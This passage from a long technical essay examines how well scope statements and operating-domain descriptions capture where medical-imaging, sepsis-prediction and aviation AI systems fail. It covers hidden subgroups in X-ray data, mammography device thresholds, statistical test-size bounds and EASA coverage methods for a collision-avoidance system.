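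One could also argue that the statement was already adequate, because it covers "suspected pneumothorax" and a pneumothorax under treatment is no longer just suspected. On that reading, the problem was that the test images didn't fit the statement. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises developers to prevent such mismatches by defining the target images before collecting any. Developers should state which disease variants, scanner types and patient groups the intended use includes, and show examples of images that fall inside and outside it.

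### Three ways to look for a hidden group

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the radiologist's search through the mistakes *error auditing*. It saves labour because the auditor needs to label only the groups that look suspicious. But it depends on the auditor noticing a pattern, and a rare group may produce too few errors to form one.

In *schema completion*, an expert lists the important subgroups beforehand and labels the test images by subgroup. The team did this for a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model found 98.1 per cent of all 643 fractures but only 90 per cent of those that the radiologist classed as subtle. Like the driving taxonomies, the list contains only what its author thought of, and it can become outdated if a new treatment leaves a new mark on the images.

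In *algorithmic measurement*, software divides the images into clusters that resemble each other in the model's internal representation, and a person then looks at the clusters with the most errors. This worked well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 84 per cent of the pneumothorax images in the cluster with few errors and 17 per cent of those in the cluster with many. The method failed on a collection of limb X-rays because the clusters barely separated images of worn joints from images of limbs with metal hardware, even though the model did much worse on the worn joints (an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.98).

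Across the datasets, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found performance differences of up to 20 per cent on clinically important subgroups, but they don't think every gap matters. Worn joints are rarely an urgent or surprising finding, so the poor result on them is unlikely to hurt anyone. A large gap therefore doesn't always justify adding a line to the scope statement.

### Groups that have no name

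Hospitals and public datasets often record only a few facts about an image, such as the patient's age and sex. More recently, researchers have tried methods that don't rely on these records to find groups on which a model performs poorly.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, studied two classifiers, one built to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and the other to detect cancer in photographs of skin. They used CLIP, a general image-recognition model, to turn each image into a list of numbers. They then clustered the images into 15 groups, based on those numbers and the classifier's answers, and measured accuracy in each group.

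To check the method, they first created groups by adding two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, to chest X-rays. They made each mark more common on images with the disease. A conventional analysis that had information about the lines but not the tag missed the larger gap in accuracy, which the tag caused. The clustering method found that gap without information about either mark.

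On unaltered chest X-rays, the classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time in most groups, but the method consistently found groups where accuracy was below 60 per cent. Sorting the same images by recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, didn't reveal any group with accuracy that low.

Among the skin photographs, the method found a group of 738 lesions, of which the classifier got only 5 per cent right. Just 17 of the lesions were malignant, so the classifier must have raised at least about 680 false alarms. This result may look worse than it is, because the method groups images partly by the classifier's answers and cancers are rare in this collection. Any group of mostly flagged lesions will therefore have low accuracy.

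The weak groups on the chest X-rays didn't correspond to age, sex or ethnicity, so they are hard to describe in a scope statement. A maker can write "not for children", but a radiographer couldn't use "not for images in group 11". A hospital could still run the clustering software on new images and monitor the weak groups. Bissoto and colleagues recommend this, alongside the usual analysis by patient group.

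In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present CAPRA, a method for finding the named groups of patients on which a model does badly. It is meant for hospitals whose records lack the facts needed to divide patients into those groups. Software guesses the missing facts, such as the patient's age bracket or the quality of the picture, from the image. The developers then correct the probabilities of these guesses using true records for a small set of patients. With the corrected guesses, they can estimate where errors concentrate and retrain the model with more weight on the groups where it does badly.

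CAPRA was tested on retinal photographs, skin photographs and chest X-rays. On the retinal images, errors depended most on age, with a gap of 18.2 percentage points between age groups. On the skin images, they depended most on the lesion's location on the body, with a gap of 50.3 points. A maker could include either age or lesion location in a scope statement.

Li and colleagues also combined CAPRA with five existing training methods on three datasets. Accuracy in the worst group improved in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was on chest X-rays, where adding CAPRA lowered the strongest method's worst-group accuracy from 77.7 to 74.5 per cent. On skin images, even the best combination was right for only 49.4 per cent of its worst group, although that task involves choosing among seven diagnoses.

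CAPRA can examine only the attributes on its list, so it would have missed chest drains unless somebody had listed them. Its guesses about patients can also be wrong. Only one test used images from a different kind of camera, a handheld one. The attribute that mattered most differed between types of image, so Li and colleagues conclude that there is "no universal subgroup taxonomy". If they are right, regulators can't solve the problem by giving every maker the same list of patient groups.

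### One threshold for three mammography machines

Commercial products have similar problems. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), a meta-analysis, compares controlled studies of tools that detect bleeding inside the skull with results from ordinary hospital use. The sensitivity of commercial tools was about 8 per cent lower in ordinary use, and about 14 per cent lower for epidural bleeds, which lie just beneath the skull. The paper attributes the drop to differences in patients, scanner settings, image quality and kinds of bleeding, so it is hard to know how much of it a finer description would have explained.

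A Swiss study isolates one cause more clearly. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial tool called ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a breast-screening programme. The tool gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. The researchers simulated a policy of recalling every woman whose score reached a threshold, and chose 23 as the best threshold for all the images together. At that threshold, the rate of cancers detected was not significantly lower than with two radiologists reading every image. The results look different when divided by machine:

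| Machine | Median score of mammograms with cancer | Cancers missed at the common threshold | Cancers missed at the machine's own best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 75 | 2 of 62 | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 74 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 28 | 12 of 33 | 8 of 33 |

The table includes only cancers that the radiologists had found. The numbers are small, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same images. The simulation also leaves out the radiologist, who in real use would read the images along with the tool. Still, a radiologist used to scores from Siemens machines could easily find a score of 28 reassuring.

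In this case a finer scope statement would very probably have helped. The tool's licence covered all mammography machines, and the screening programme didn't know about the difference beforehand. According to an executive of iCAD, the tool's maker, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company had published no details. If it had named the machines its evidence came from, as the indication for IDx-DR names a camera, the programme would have had a reason to test its Philips machines first. Blum and colleagues suspect that the tool had too little training on Philips images, but they allow for other explanations, such as differences in image processing.

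A description that names only the manufacturer of the imaging machine may still be too coarse. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on images of 115,973 women from five British screening services. It performed about equally well on Hologic, Siemens and GE machines. Among Hologic machines, however, it flagged 10.9 per cent of women for recall on a newer model, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3 per cent on an older one. A scope statement that listed only "Hologic machines" would have been clear, but it would not have revealed this difference.

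A description that specifies the model of the machine may still be too coarse. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, describes a British regional programme in which the vendor's threshold led to a recall rate of 48.3 per cent. Local adjustment reduced the rate to 13 per cent, but a later upgrade to the software on the mammography machines roughly tripled it. Nobody could have described the effects of that upgrade in advance, but if the scope statement had named the software version used in testing, the upgraded machines would have been outside the scope until somebody checked them.

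### Two-year-olds are not small teenagers

Makers of chest X-ray tools often restrict them to adults, and doctors wonder whether the tools would work on children. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) tested one such product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, on children. It did well overall, but significantly better at ages 7 to 14 than at ages 2 to 6. Young children have a visible thymus, a gland in the chest that shrinks later, and the software could mistake its shadow for an enlarged heart.

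Adding "and children" to the intended use of adult-trained software can be too coarse, because the software may miss many cases in the youngest children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (2026), a review, summarises a 2024 study by Shin in which such software, at the standard threshold, found only half of the pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs) in children under two. Its AUCs in children were 0.973 to 0.996 for four conditions, including pneumothorax, and someone who saw only those figures might have extended the intended use to all children.

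The attribute that mattered here was the patient's age, which is on every request form, and doctors already knew that infants have different anatomy. A statement with a separate line for the youngest children would have prompted somebody to test the software on them, but it would not have made the software better at reading their X-rays. When Shin lowered the threshold to suit children, sensitivity in the youngest group rose only from 0.5 to 0.6.

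### Failures that better wording would not have prevented

Some tools fail because the model is poor, and a more detailed description of patients and hospitals can't fix that. The best-known example is a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

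*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the way Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and counted the illness as starting when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model that learns from such data may predict mainly what doctors have already noticed. This is a problem with H rather than C. A plain definition of the predicted event might have exposed it, but more detail about the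 hospitals or patients would not have.

The description of the hospitals also mattered. A later study, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, compared nine hospitals using records of more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, and the researchers suggested that it might be most useful where patients are less severely ill. That would have been valuable in the scope statement, but the evidence for it comes from 2020 to 2022, when the model was already in wide use.

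Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), hospitals train this version on their own records, and it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. Because the patients were the same, the improvement must have come from the model. This is good evidence that much of the original trouble had little to do with how the conditions of use were described.

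The new version still behaves differently from hospital to hospital. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. This condition is exact and any hospital can check it, but a hospital can't learn from the wording how many patients it excludes. Under this rule, Wong and colleagues had to leave out 9.8 per cent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1 per cent at Michigan.

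Conditions can also change after somebody has described them correctly. Kelly and colleagues set the thresholds for Google's mammography system using images from around 2016, then ran it at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24 without letting it influence anyone's care. At the two services that ran these sites, the system flagged 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women for recall, while the first human reader recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. The system still ranked images as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, but the thresholds no longer suited the images. Kelly and colleagues point to newer machines, a different mix of cases and human readers who had become more selective. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, which lowered the system's recall rates to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

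If the scope statement had included a date, such as "tested on images from 2016", the services would have known that the evidence was old. They could not have learned from the date whether the system would now recall too many women or too few, which they found out by running it on their own patients.

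## How much evidence does each further distinction cost?

A maker who adds "in patients without a chest drain" to a scope statement has to find enough such patients to test the tool on. Each further distinction divides the test data again, and the groups can soon become too small to support claims about them.

### What an overall rate allows in a small group

Let p be the overall failure rate, and let G be a group that makes up a share d of all use. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates inside and outside the group:

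*p = d × P(H | G) + (1 − d) × P(H | not G).*

The second term can't be negative, so d × P(H | G) is at most p, and therefore

*P(H | G) ≤ p/d.*

Suppose the X-ray tool fails on 0.1 per cent of images, and 1 per cent of images come from patients with a pacemaker. The failure rate on those patients' images could be as high as 10 per cent. In 100,000 images, there would be 100 failures and 1,000 images from patients with a pacemaker, and all 100 failures could be among those 1,000.

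Real groups usually do better than this worst case, but not always by much. In the Swiss mammography study, the tool missed 16 of 115 cancers at the common threshold, and 33 of the 115 came from Philips machines. Given only these totals, the miss rate on Philips machines could have been as high as 16 in 33, or 48 per cent. The actual rate was 12 in 33, or 36 per cent.

The bound is no help for very small groups. If a system fails in 0.1 per cent of all cases, it could still fail in every case from a group that makes up one in a thousand.

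### Three thousand trials for one cell

The alternative is to test the group directly. If the true failure rate in a cell is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to make that chance 5 per cent or less at r = 0.001:

*0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.*

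The number of trials needed is about 3/r, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 failure-free trials. If the tester allows one failure in the 0.1 per cent test, the number of trials rises from about 3,000 to about 4,700, and if the tester allows two, it rises to about 6,300.

The trials must be independent and of the right kind. Ten X-rays of the same patient don't count as ten trials, and if "failure" means missing a collapsed lung, only X-rays of collapsed lungs count.

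Suppose a scope statement has five attributes with four values each, such as four age bands and four types of scanner. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent in each cell takes 1,024 × 2,995 trials, or about 3.07 million. With only 2,995 trials in total, each cell would get about three, and three trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent.

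Even 3 million trials leave a problem, because each cell has its own 5 per cent risk of error. If all 1,024 cells were slightly worse than promised, about 51 of them would still pass by luck. A hospital may want 95 per cent confidence that *every* cell on the developer's list of passes deserves to be there. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of cells. This works because the chance of making at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of the individual errors. Each cell then has a permitted risk of 0.05/1,024, or about 0.000049, and

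*n ≥ ln 0.000049 / ln 0.999 ≈ 9,920.*

Multiplied by 1,024, that comes to about 10.2 million trials.

The developer needs the extra 7 million trials only if they want to drop the cells that fail and keep the claim for the rest. If they instead make a single claim, "the rate is below 0.1 per cent in every cell", and withdraw all of it if any cell shows a failure, 3 million trials are enough. A cell with a rate of 0.1 per cent or more has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing its own test, so the whole claim has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing wrongly.

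However, very few systems could pass the all-or-nothing version. A system ten times better than promised would still fail once in 10,000 trials in every cell. In 3.07 million trials, it would fail about 307 times, with the failures spread across about 265 of the 1,024 cells. Its developer would have to run more trials so that each cell could have a few failures and still pass.

### Guarantees for every group of a given size

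Instead of listing cells, a developer could also set a very strict limit on the average failure rate. By the p/d bound, an overall rate below 0.001/1,024, or about one in a million, guarantees a rate below 0.1 per cent in every group that makes up at least 1/1,024 of use. Showing that the overall rate is this low takes about 3.07 million failure-free trials drawn from ordinary use, the same number as testing the 1,024 cells one by one. The guarantee also covers groups of at least that size that nobody has thought of.

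A better method might protect all those groups with less evidence. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied a version of this question for prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain a future outcome. In their example, a doctor tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. Such statements could be right for 95 per cent of patients on average but wrong for everyone under 25, if there are few enough of those patients. Earlier work had proved that if patients' attributes vary continuously and we assume nothing about the data, only intervals of infinite average width can guarantee a 95 per cent chance of being right for each individual patient.

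Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee, which applies to every group above a certain size. If X stands for a patient's attributes, Y for the outcome and I(X) for the interval, then whatever distribution the data come from,

*P(Y is in I(X) | X is in G) ≥ 1 − α for every group G with P(X is in G) ≥ d.*

With α = 0.05 and d = 0.1, the intervals must be right at least 95 per cent of the time in any group that includes at least a tenth of patients.

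One way to achieve this is to demand an average success rate of 1 − αd, which here is 99.5 per cent. If only 0.5 per cent of all intervals are wrong, at most 5 per cent can be wrong within a tenth of the patients. This is the p/d bound again. The main theorem of Barber and colleagues is that no other method does essentially better. Let L(q) be the smallest average width that intervals could have while being right with probability q, if their designer knew the true distribution of the data. Then any method that provides the guarantee has an average width of at least

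*the minimum, over c from 0 to 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαd).*

At c = 1 this is L(1 − αd), the width needed for the stricter average. Smaller values of c allow for methods that sometimes return an empty interval at random and widen the others to compensate. The theorem assumes that no exact combination of attributes has positive probability, which is true if at least one attribute, such as weight, varies continuously.

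How much a stricter average widens the intervals depends on the data. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, going from 95 to 99.5 per cent makes the intervals about 43 per cent wider, so "10 to 15 mmHg" becomes roughly "9 to 16". That may be tolerable, but the developer also needs more evidence. In split conformal prediction, a standard method, the developer sets aside some cases, measures how far off the predictions were, and chooses a width that would have been enough for the required share of them. A finite interval requires at least 19 such cases at 95 per cent and 199 at 99.5 per cent.

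The theorem is about the width of intervals, so it doesn't apply directly to a claim that an X-ray tool misses fewer than one collapsed lung in a thousand. The p/d argument does apply, because it works for any kind of error. If the software always gives the same answer to the same image, some group also reaches the p/d limit. One such group contains all the images on which the tool fails, plus enough images on which it succeeds to make up 1 per cent of use. If the overall failure rate is 0.1 per cent, the rate in this group is exactly 10 per cent. So nobody can promise a failure rate below 10 per cent for every conceivable group of that size without lowering the overall rate.

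Such a group would be useless in a scope statement, because nobody could tell which images belong to it without knowing where the tool fails. Barber and colleagues similarly argue that patients would want their doctor's statement to be accurate for people like them, and wouldn't care whether it was accurate for an arbitrary collection of dissimilar people.

Guarantees become attainable when somebody chooses a limited class of groups beforehand, such as men under 25, men aged 25 to 35 and so on. The condition is then

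*P(Y is in I(X) | X is in G) ≥ 1 − α for every group G in the chosen class with P(X is in G) ≥ d.*

Barber and colleagues propose calculating how wide the interval must be for each group in the class that includes the patient and has enough data, then using the widest.

How well this works depends on how rich the class is. Mathematicians measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can split in every possible way. If the groups are all the circles drawn on a chart of age against weight, the VC dimension is only 3. When the VC dimension is small compared with dn/(log n)², where n is the number of data points, the intervals are nearly as narrow as the best intervals of the same form. When it exceeds roughly twice the number of data points, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee is again no better than a stricter average.

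Scope statements should therefore use a modest number of groups, chosen before testing. The mathematics doesn't determine which groups to choose, a question philosophers call the reference class problem.

A more recent compromise doesn't treat every group equally. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the error rate as varying from patient to patient, and limit its overall size instead of its maximum. ("Coverage" means how often the intervals contain the outcome.) They mainly use the L² norm, the square root of the average squared error rate, which gives more weight to high rates. If the norm is at most 5 per cent, for example, at most 1 per cent of patients can have an error rate of 50 per cent or more, because 0.05²/0.5² = 0.01. An ordinary average of 5 per cent would allow up to 10 per cent of patients to have such a rate.

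The guarantee is exact for any amount of data and requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. But the rates that Lee and Ren control are smoothed, such as averages over people similar to the patient, and a few can still be high. They tested the method on simulated data and on measurements of abalone, a sea snail. They warn that dividing a small or moderate dataset into many fixed groups may produce intervals too wide to be useful.

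### Completeness in European aviation

The same arithmetic applies in aviation when regulators ask for evidence from the whole ODD. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on how it expects to approve machine learning in aviation. EASA wants applicants to check that their data are complete with respect to the AI/ML constituent ODD, which describes the operating conditions of the machine-learning component. One method it suggests is to divide the range of possible inputs into cells, which it calls hypercubes (boxes with many dimensions), and count the data points in each.

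The number of boxes depends on the "granularity required" for each operating parameter, but EASA doesn't specify that granularity or how many points a box should contain. It says people have to assess completeness case by case, which usually takes a lot of expert work and judgement. It also wants applicants to verify that the model stays stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout its ODD, including at the edges.

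Other parts of the guidance increase the amount of data an applicant needs. For safety-related uses, the test data must not share any data points with the training data. If a developer changes the data or the model after a test reveals a shortcoming, the test set may no longer be valid, and they may have to collect another. In the example with 1,024 cells, that could mean a further 3 million trials. Statistical theory doesn't yet do much to reduce the amount of data needed. EASA notes that general mathematical limits on how much worse a neural network will do on new data are often too loose to be useful unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data.

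The concept paper is not binding, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. The agency is also developing formal rules in response to the EU's AI Act. It published its first proposal, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026, but had not yet responded to the comments by September (Ryan 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a draft of the next concept paper, which extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to operations with no human user present. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August 2026.

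### Filling the cells for a collision-avoidance system

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center tried to turn the demand for completeness into a procedure engineers can follow. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* divides the ODD into cells, called bin combinations, and requires at least one data point in every cell that matters. They contrast this with an earlier report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, which also proposed dividing the ODD and counting examples. That report demonstrated the check only on a small table of missions against environments, and judged the result by eye.

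The method has five steps:

1. *Grouping.* Engineers combine related parameters. For example, they might merge the type and the intensity of precipitation into one parameter, after checking that this doesn't hide a difference that matters for safety.
2. *Dependencies.* They work out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the relationship follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
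3. *Constraints.* They use the dependencies to remove combinations that can't occur or can't be dangerous. If they are unsure about a combination, they keep it.
4. *Bins.* They divide the range of each remaining parameter into intervals, with narrower ones where small differences affect safety more.
5. *Coverage.* They count how many of the remaining combinations contain data, and create new test scenarios for the empty ones until none are left.

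Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots on vertical manoeuvres to avoid a collision. Five variables describe an encounter between the pilot's aircraft and another one, the intruder:

| Variable | Range | Original bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
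| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |

The original bins give 55,296,000 combinations from only five variables. The team reduced two variables to a single bin each. They reasoned that the previous advice doesn't describe the aircraft's positions or movements, and their scenarios kept the intruder in level flight. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations. They skipped the grouping step because there were so few variables.

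The first constraint comes from the limit on how fast an aircraft can climb or descend. At 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft closes about 53 feet of altitude per second. The team counts anything within 100 feet as a near miss, so with t seconds left, only intruders within

*100 + 53.3 × t feet*

of the aircraft's altitude can matter. At ten seconds that is about 630 feet, and from about 26 seconds upwards it includes the whole range of 1,500 feet. The second constraint removes encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together the constraints reduced the 192,000 combinations to 76,416, a cut of about 60 per cent.

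The team then checked how many of these combinations appeared in 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. Before they applied the constraints, the data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36 per cent. Afterwards the data covered 2,001 of 76,416, or 2.62 per cent. Coverage fell because the constraints removed a larger share of the covered combinations than of the empty ones.

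Nobody had designed those simulations to cover the ODD, so their poor coverage is less damning than it sounds. But it shows that the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its coverage. Spread evenly, the 1.97 million rows would have put about ten in each of the 192,000 combinations. Instead, almost 97 per cent of the combinations were empty, and the rest held about 305 rows each on average.

Stefani and colleagues' claim that the reduction keeps every combination relevant to safety seems too strong. Most of the reduction came from fixing two variables, which cut the number of combinations by 99.7 per cent before the constraints removed any. Filling every remaining cell would provide no evidence about intruders that climb or descend, although real ones do both. The team notes that the first constraint would have to allow for both aircraft's speeds if intruders could climb or descend.

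The second constraint is also doubtful for this kind of system. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 300 feet below the intruder and descending, with 40 seconds left. The aircraft are moving apart, so the method discards the case. But if the system wrongly tells the pilot to climb, the pilot could easily reach the intruder's altitude in time. Discarding the case therefore assumes that the software won't give bad advice, which is what the tests should check.

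### What one data point in a cell is worth

A cell counts as covered once it contains one data point. Even if the system gave the right advice there, that rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent in each of the 76,416 cells would take about 229 million failure-free trials, or about 1.1 billion with the Bonferroni correction. A fast simulator might run that many trials for a small network with five inputs, but nobody could run them with real aircraft.

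The researchers say coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient. They point to an old observation from software testing that running faulty code doesn't always reveal the fault, because the fault must also corrupt the program's internal state and the corruption must reach the output. A data point in a cell guarantees only that the test exercised the system there.

Full coverage is still useful, because an empty cell is definitely a gap, and a list of empty cells shows testers where to look next. But coverage doesn't measure failure rates. A developer who reports "100 per cent coverage of the ODD" has shown that they tested every cell of their own grid at least once. If they drew the grid with wider bins, they would reach 100 per cent sooner but know less about the system.

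### Getting by with fewer trials

Developers have several ways to avoid testing every cell thousands of times, but each depends on an assumption about the cells they didn't test thoroughly. The table gives the approximate number of failure-free trials needed for the example with five attributes of four values each. The trials must show that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence in each claim.

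| Approach | Trials | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 1,024 cells separately | 3.07 million | Each cell is uniform enough for one rate to describe it |
| Pool similar values, leaving two per attribute | 96,000 | Pooled cells have about the same failure rate |
| Test every pair of values | 48,000 | No failure depends on three or more attributes at once |
| Sample in proportion to use | 3,000 | The mix of use is known and stable, and only the average matters |

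*Pooling* means treating similar cells as one. If a developer merges the four values of each attribute into two, 2⁵ = 32 cells remain, and testing each takes 2,995 trials, or about 96,000 in total. This is reasonable if the merged cells fail at similar rates, which is the condition Wiesbrock suggested for deciding when to stop dividing an ontology. If they don't, the p/d bound applies inside each pool. Each pool contains 32 of the original cells, so if these are equally common, a pooled failure rate of 0.1 per cent allows a rate as high as 3.2 per cent in one of them.

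Stefani and colleagues recommend checking a merger by temporarily dividing the merged range again to see whether new dangerous behaviour appears. This check might reveal a large difference with relatively few trials. For instance, 50 trials in a cell that fails 10 per cent of the time would almost certainly include a failure. But 50 trials would probably include no failures in a cell that fails 1 per cent of the time, which is still ten times the promised rate.

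*Testing combinations of a few attributes* works because each test case includes many pairs. A single X-ray has one age band, one scanner type, one view, one setting and one level of image quality, which makes ten pairs of values. Five attributes with four values each give 160 such pairs, and 16 carefully chosen combinations out of the 1,024 include all of them. Running 2,995 trials on each of the 16 takes about 48,000 trials.

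Pairwise testing relies on the assumption that one or two attributes are enough to explain any unusually high failure rate. But a driving system might work well at night, in the rain and on newly painted roads, and with any two of these together, yet fail when all three coincide. The 16 combinations include only a quarter of the possible triples, so the tests have a three-in-four chance of missing this failure. Including every triple takes at least 64 combinations, or about 192,000 trials, and those tests could still miss a failure that depends on four attributes. Nobody can tell from the pairwise results alone whether failures that depend on three or more attributes exist.

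*Weighting by frequency of use* requires the least evidence. If testers draw 2,995 cases at random from real use and find no failures, they can claim an average failure rate below 0.1 per cent without testing each cell. A group that makes up 1 per cent of use gets about 30 of these cases, enough to show only that its failure rate is below about 10 per cent. The p/d bound gives the same limit.

Developers can also use frequencies to decide which cells to skip. As with use outside the scope, skipped cells can add no more to the overall failure rate than their share of use. Skipping cells that make up 0.01 per cent of use adds at most 0.01 percentage points, which is small beside a promised limit of 0.1 per cent. This may be worthwhile when thousands of cells are extremely rare, but the limit applies only to the average failure rate, and people in the skipped cells get no assurance.

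If every cell must be covered, knowing how often each one occurs doesn't reduce the number of cells. Stefani and colleagues would let engineers remove combinations with a negligible probability, but only if the certification authority accepts this. They treat physically impossible combinations differently, because engineers can remove those without estimating their probability.

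## Do the described conditions match what the system is sensitive to?

Testing every cell of a grid is worthwhile only if the cells separate situations in which the system behaves differently. People tend to define the cells by distinctions that matter to people, such as fog, night or heavy rain. A neural network that processes camera images receives numbers for the colour and brightness of each point, not the label "fog", and it responds to patterns in those numbers that may have no name.

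Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that this mismatch makes detailed scope statements misleading. In ordinary engineering, engineers can build a physical part for a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor shows when the temperature leaves that range. A human operator also understands the surroundings in roughly the way the designers did, and so can notice when something is wrong. Neither safeguard works for machine learning. One recognition program labelled street art on a building as a bus. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and each time it lost track of where the pedestrian was going.

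Ryan and McDermid think that a tighter description, more edge cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes", perhaps at a cost out of proportion to the benefit. They also worry that the extra work will make people more confident than they should be. Suppose a driving system misses one pedestrian in 100 at night, always because of a certain pattern on the person's coat. The developer divides "night" into four levels of darkness, tests each one, and finds the same miss rate in all four. The developer has run four times as many trials and can truthfully report testing four levels of darkness, but the system still misses people wearing that pattern.

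This short position paper reports no experiment, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. The model that labelled a road as vegetation beside a flat meadow fits the objection well, and so do the poorly classified groups of chest X-rays that matched no recorded attribute. But some things that affect a network are ordinary human categories that nobody had thought to check. Radiologists had a name for the chest drain that misled the pneumothorax model, and the make of a mammography machine is printed on the machine.

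A scope statement can still be checked even if the network responds to patterns that don't match the described conditions. The claim "misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 in fog" is either true or false, and an auditor with visibility records can identify which cases occurred in fog. But the mismatch weakens the inference from the foggy scenes in the test to other foggy scenes, because scenes that look alike to a person may differ in ways that affect the network.

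### Probing the model for its own limits

Ryan and McDermid would still use the human description to design and train the model. Engineers would then probe the trained model to find its actual operating domain, the conditions it can handle, and compare that with the description. For each gap, they would look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system. For instance, if the model mistakes murals for buses, a laser scanner could show that the "bus" is flat. They would retrain the model only if the gap was dangerous and nothing else dealt with it better.

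The hard part is translating findings about the model's internals into terms a safety engineer can use. Ryan and McDermid say they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be". Research on hidden stratification suggests the approach sometimes works, since clustering by a model's internal representation revealed the chest drains but failed on the limb X-rays.

Retraining may also change the model's actual domain while the human description stays the same. Engineers would then have to repeat the probing and perhaps redesign the safeguards, which could be a heavy burden for a company that updates its model every month.

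### Two levels of description in aviation

European aviation guidance from EASA partly answers the objection, because it asks for one description of the whole system and a more detailed one of the part that learns. EASA calls that part the *AI/ML constituent*. It consists of at least one item containing a machine-learning model, plus the ordinary hardware and software that prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs. EASA asks for the second description because one written at the level of detail that suits a whole aircraft system is too coarse for choosing training data.

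The names are confusing, because EASA took a term from driving and moved it down a level:

| What the term describes | In driving | In EASA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What the world is really like | Operational domain | No fixed term |
| The conditions the whole system is meant for | Operational design domain (ODD) | Operational domain (OD) |
| The conditions the learning component is meant for | No separate term in J3016 | AI/ML constituent ODD |

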